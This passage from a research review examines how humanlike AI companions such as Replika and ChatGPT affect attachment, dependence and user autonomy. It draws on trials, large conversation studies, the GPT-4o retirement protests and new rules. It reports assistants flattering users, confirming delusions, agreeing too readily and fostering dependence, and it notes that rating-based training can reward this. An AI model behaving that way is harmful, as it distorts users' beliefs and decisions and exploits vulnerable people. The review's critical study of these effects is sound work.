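At the end, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the other group after one and two weeks, but this difference was gone by day 21. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects smaller than about half a standard deviation, so it rules out only large average effects.

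Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users who had wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised Replika more, and that those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect on their social lives. They suggest that the desire for company leads to the social effect through anthropomorphism, a pattern statisticians call mediation. They see this as a possible cause for concern, although the people who anthropomorphised Replika most tended to say that it had helped their relationships.

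As in the experiment on investment advice, how human each person found the chatbot was not randomly assigned, so the link could have another cause. For instance, people who found Replika helpful may have come to see it as more human.

Some word-game players attributed humanlike qualities to the games, and those who did also reported larger social effects. This link was about as strong for the games as for Replika (0.31 and 0.30 in the mediation model). Wordle is unlikely to affect friendships by seeming to have a mind, so part of the link probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires. Anthropomorphism also did not predict scores on the separate, more detailed scale of social health. The link between wanting company and seeing humanlike qualities, however, did seem specific to the chatbot.

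### Who was most affected

The DeepMind report predicted that lonely people would be at particular risk, but the trials only partly support this. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, loneliness at the start did not predict how much people anthropomorphised Replika, but wanting company at that moment did. The 31 Replika users with the most signs of psychological vulnerability, such as low self-esteem or several mental health conditions, also did not report larger social effects than the other 47.

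Fang and colleagues found that dependence at the end of the month was higher among people who had used companion chatbots before, those who trusted the chatbot more, and those who thought it shared their emotions. These analyses were exploratory, and participants answered the questions about trust and shared emotion at the end of the study, when dependence might already have changed how they saw the chatbot.

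In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the highest risk came from combining a warm model with emotional conversation. Emotional topics increased people's reliance on the AI by 8.61 points, about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. All three trials paid volunteers for short daily sessions, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours during a crisis.

### Whether this counts as dependence

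Some researchers object that these studies use "attachment" and "addiction" too loosely. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) describes the stricter definition from research on human relationships. People seek out an attachment figure, find comfort in it when distressed, gain the confidence to explore from it, and suffer when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues' question about sadness covers only the distress of separation. Julian De Freitas, whose work appears in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, argues that attachment theory does fit AI companions, because they engage the psychological systems through which people give and receive care. That may be true of some long-term users but not of people who feel only a little sad when separated from an AI.

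The objection to the term "addiction" is stronger. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) warns against calling intensive or habitual use an addiction without convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, found that many studies use the framework of behavioural addiction, although there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction.

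According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), some existing questionnaires may confuse emotional with functional dependence. A student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT could then get a similar score to someone who cannot sleep without talking to it. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated the evidence from 22 empirical studies in this area, 16 as weaker and 6 as moderate. Yan did the grading alone, so another reader might have scored them differently.

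The critics seem right that none of the three trials demonstrated addiction. In Fang and colleagues' study, the average dependence score after a week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used chatbots for emotional conversation became more attached to them but not more dependent.

Still, Kirk and colleagues' randomised result does not depend on the label. Relationship-seeking AI made people sadder to stop and more interested in AI companionship, but did not make them measurably better off. The autonomy concern in the DeepMind report was that people would find it hard to leave, and the most direct evidence on that is reassuring. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, compared with 62% of the people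 who had played word games.

### Turning the dose down

Developers could respond by making assistants less relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked.

Users might lose little if assistants were less warm. Participants found the colder versions just as helpful, and most of the gap in engagement disappeared within a month. But the benefit would also be modest, since about 21% of people using relationship-avoiding versions showed the dependency profile, compared with 25% of those using the warmer ones. Moving from the typical 2025 model to a neutral one would be a smaller change than the trial tested, so its effect would probably be smaller too.

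Making an assistant as cold as possible could also cause problems. At the coldest setting, 16% of people who said goodbye felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. In Fang and colleagues' trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than heavy users of text, although this comparison also depends on how long people chose to talk.

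Discouraging emotional conversation altogether would be harder to justify. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI intervention designed for psychological support with group therapy and a waiting list among 977 university students. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen more and wellbeing had risen more in the AI group than in either of the others. The trial did not test humanlike design, but it suggests that emotional conversations with AI can help when the system is designed for them.

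A moderate reduction therefore looks workable, but developers may have little reason to try it. They usually train models on preferences people express after a single interaction, when relationship-seeking versions have their biggest advantage.

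## Evidence from real use, product changes and new rules

The trials probably included few of the people of most concern in the DeepMind report, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to join a study. An outcome that affects one person in a thousand would also occur only about twice among 2,000 participants. Companies' usage records cover millions of conversations, including some with people in crisis. But the companies did not randomly assign users to more or less humanlike assistants, so researchers who find attachment in the records cannot tell whether the design caused it.

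### A small group accounts for much of the emotional use

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They analysed about 6,000 users who spoke mainly English and had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

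Even in this group, most people showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell. It rose for a small number, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

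Records like these don't show whether a humanlike voice draws out emotion, because people who want an emotional conversation may be more likely to choose voice. In a separate set of about 399,000 conversations from late 2024, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text chatbot's messages were, if anything, more emotional.

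In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, may be too attached to the chatbot in any given week, according to Platformer. The estimate depends on what OpenAI counts as "potentially heightened" attachment.

Personal use of chatbots is far more common than the emotional attachment OpenAI counts. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for things like relationship advice or social connection. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), an OpenAI employee gave *The New York Times* an internal document that put the share of ChatGPT conversations seeking life advice at about 15%. Nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. Most people who discuss their private lives with a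 chatbot apparently do not become attached enough for OpenAI to count them.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked directly for losses of autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it made someone's beliefs less accurate, led them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or led them to act against their values.

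Anthropic illustrates the three distortions with a user going through a difficult period with a partner. If the assistant agrees without question that the partner is manipulative, it may distort the user's beliefs. If it tells the user to put self-protection before communication, it may displace a value the user holds. If it drafts an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may have done something they otherwise would not have.

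Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person deeply values or what they did after the chat, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to a patient's reliance on a doctor for both information and treatment, which creates potential for disempowerment even though a good doctor does not disempower the patient.

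About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion. The rate was about one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

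| Amplifying factor | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

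Distortion potential generally rose with the severity of each factor. Signs that this potential had led to actual harm also rose, most of all with authority projection and attachment. This fits the DeepMind report's claim that attachment exposes people to harm. However, one AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both the factors and the distortions from the same transcripts, so a very emotional conversation may have raised both ratings.

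The severe rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. Some cases labeled as authority projection were the reverse, with users requiring Claude to call them "Master".

Signs of actual harm were rarer. About one conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a distorted belief, roughly a tenth as many as had at least moderate potential for it. About one in 5,600 showed a user acting against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, roughly a fiftieth as many as had at least moderate potential for distorted actions. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so.

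### Giving up autonomy voluntarily

The DeepMind report's definition of autonomy requires freedom from undue outside pressure, but Claude seldom pressured anyone in these conversations. Users asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted Claude's answer.

Sharma and colleagues worry about deference when the resulting judgement or action does not reflect what the person cares about. They do not treat deference as a problem in itself, since people can choose to follow advice and be glad they did. One sign of a problem is a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message they sent. This threat differs from emotional dependence, because a person can hand over a single important decision without feeling any bond.

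It is also unclear how much of this is due to Claude seeming human, because the study did not compare Claude with a less humanlike version. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude agreed too readily, and a tool with no personality could also write someone's break-up message. But most attached users had bonded with the AI itself, not with a character they had invented for it, so Claude's ordinary manner may be enough for people to become attached.

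In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's output and regretted it, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, which they had no reason to complain about if they still held them.

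Companies that train assistants on such ratings could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, using a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be newer models, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. It could also be a change in who leaves ratings, since people have fewer basic errors to report as models improve.

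A comparison group can bring researchers closer to a causal answer. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who posted in Reddit forums about companion chatbots with others who did not use them. According to Aalto University's summary, companions comfort lonely users but may deepen their distress over time. However, people whose lives are getting worse may be more likely to seek out a companion. The study also cannot isolate the effect of humanlike features, because it compares having a companion with having none.

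### When a company changes the companion

A product update can serve as a natural experiment on users' attachment to an AI assistant, because many users lose something familiar at once, for a reason unrelated to their own lives. If they react as people do to losing a friend, they were probably attached before the update.

In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, suddenly removed the app's erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too, and some felt romantically rejected. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

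For a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, as Boles describes. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased. Some users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about such a loss, roughly 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

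These reactions are much stronger than the mild sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues measured in their trial. But the percentages are shares of posts, not of users, and an unpopular update may prompt posts from people who otherwise wouldn't have written. Reddit users are also more likely than most to use the apps heavily, and a post that mentions depression doesn't establish that the writer has it. De Freitas suspects that both the users' circumstances and the design of the apps contribute.

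### Were users mourning a friend or defending a product?

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it, after users protested under #keep4o. The company later retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Three analyses of the protests found different amounts of attachment.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the sample is small and came mostly from X, so it is weak evidence about Japanese and English speakers in general.

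*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it as a tool, for instance in creative work, and 6% did both. About 59% of all posts fitted none of the study's categories.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest analysis, covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts, allowing up to two reasons per post. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% cited users' rights and 28% said nothing else was as good.

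Many protesters, then, were defending a product that worked for them or objecting to a decision made without them. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In Lai's sample, posts that used words such as "forced" were more than three times as likely as others to make claims about rights, but no more likely to express grief. Only 31 posts used such language.

Other users were defending a bond they valued. Their grief does not show that the bond was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes users who write instructions for their companions so that the relationship can survive model updates. These users seem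 well aware that their companion is software controlled by a company.

The protests are better evidence that attachment leaves people vulnerable to a company's decisions. A user can enter the relationship freely, benefit from it and still have no say in when it ends. None of the three analyses can show how common this is, because they sampled people who were posting about GPT-4o.

### The developer's dilemma

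OpenAI had reasons to move people off GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether newer models were safer. It ran GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family, through 14 scripted emotional conversations, and an AI judge scored the replies out of ten.

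GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, averaging 9.20 against 8.41. The gap was much larger in a conversation where a child disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini's advice was rated less safe (9.28 against 9.70) because it was more willing to give advice better left to professionals.

The two models' empathy scores were almost identical, but that is not enough to support Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users were wrong to think the newer models had lost their empathy. Every model was instructed to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in how they usually respond. The scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little room to detect a difference.

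Still, the crisis results show why a developer might want to retire a popular older model. Keeping it may expose some vulnerable users to worse replies, but removing it hurts people who are attached to it, some of whom are also vulnerable. Naito argues that the choice gets harder with time because growing attachment makes later safety changes more difficult, both commercially and politically.

Naito recommends rolling new models out gradually and running the old and new models side by side for a period. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships should end. Advance notice alone may not be enough, since #keep4o posts peaked around the 2026 retirement, which OpenAI had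 announced beforehand.

Reducing an assistant's warmth should be easier before people become attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the people who came to like the colder versions were not giving up a companion they already had. The decision is much harder for a developer who waits until millions of people have used a warm assistant for a year.

### Rules on companion chatbots

Italy acted against Replika under data protection law and fined its developer, Luka, 5 million euros in 2025. California has a law specifically for companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referral to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, they must also take steps against sexually explicit content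 and give reminders, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. The law does little about adults who know they are talking to software and depend on it anyway. China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules for humanlike interactive services, published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to create dependence or replace social contact, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required notice before a service is withdrawn, which addresses the harm that Replika and GPT-4o users described. The binding rules may differ from the draft.
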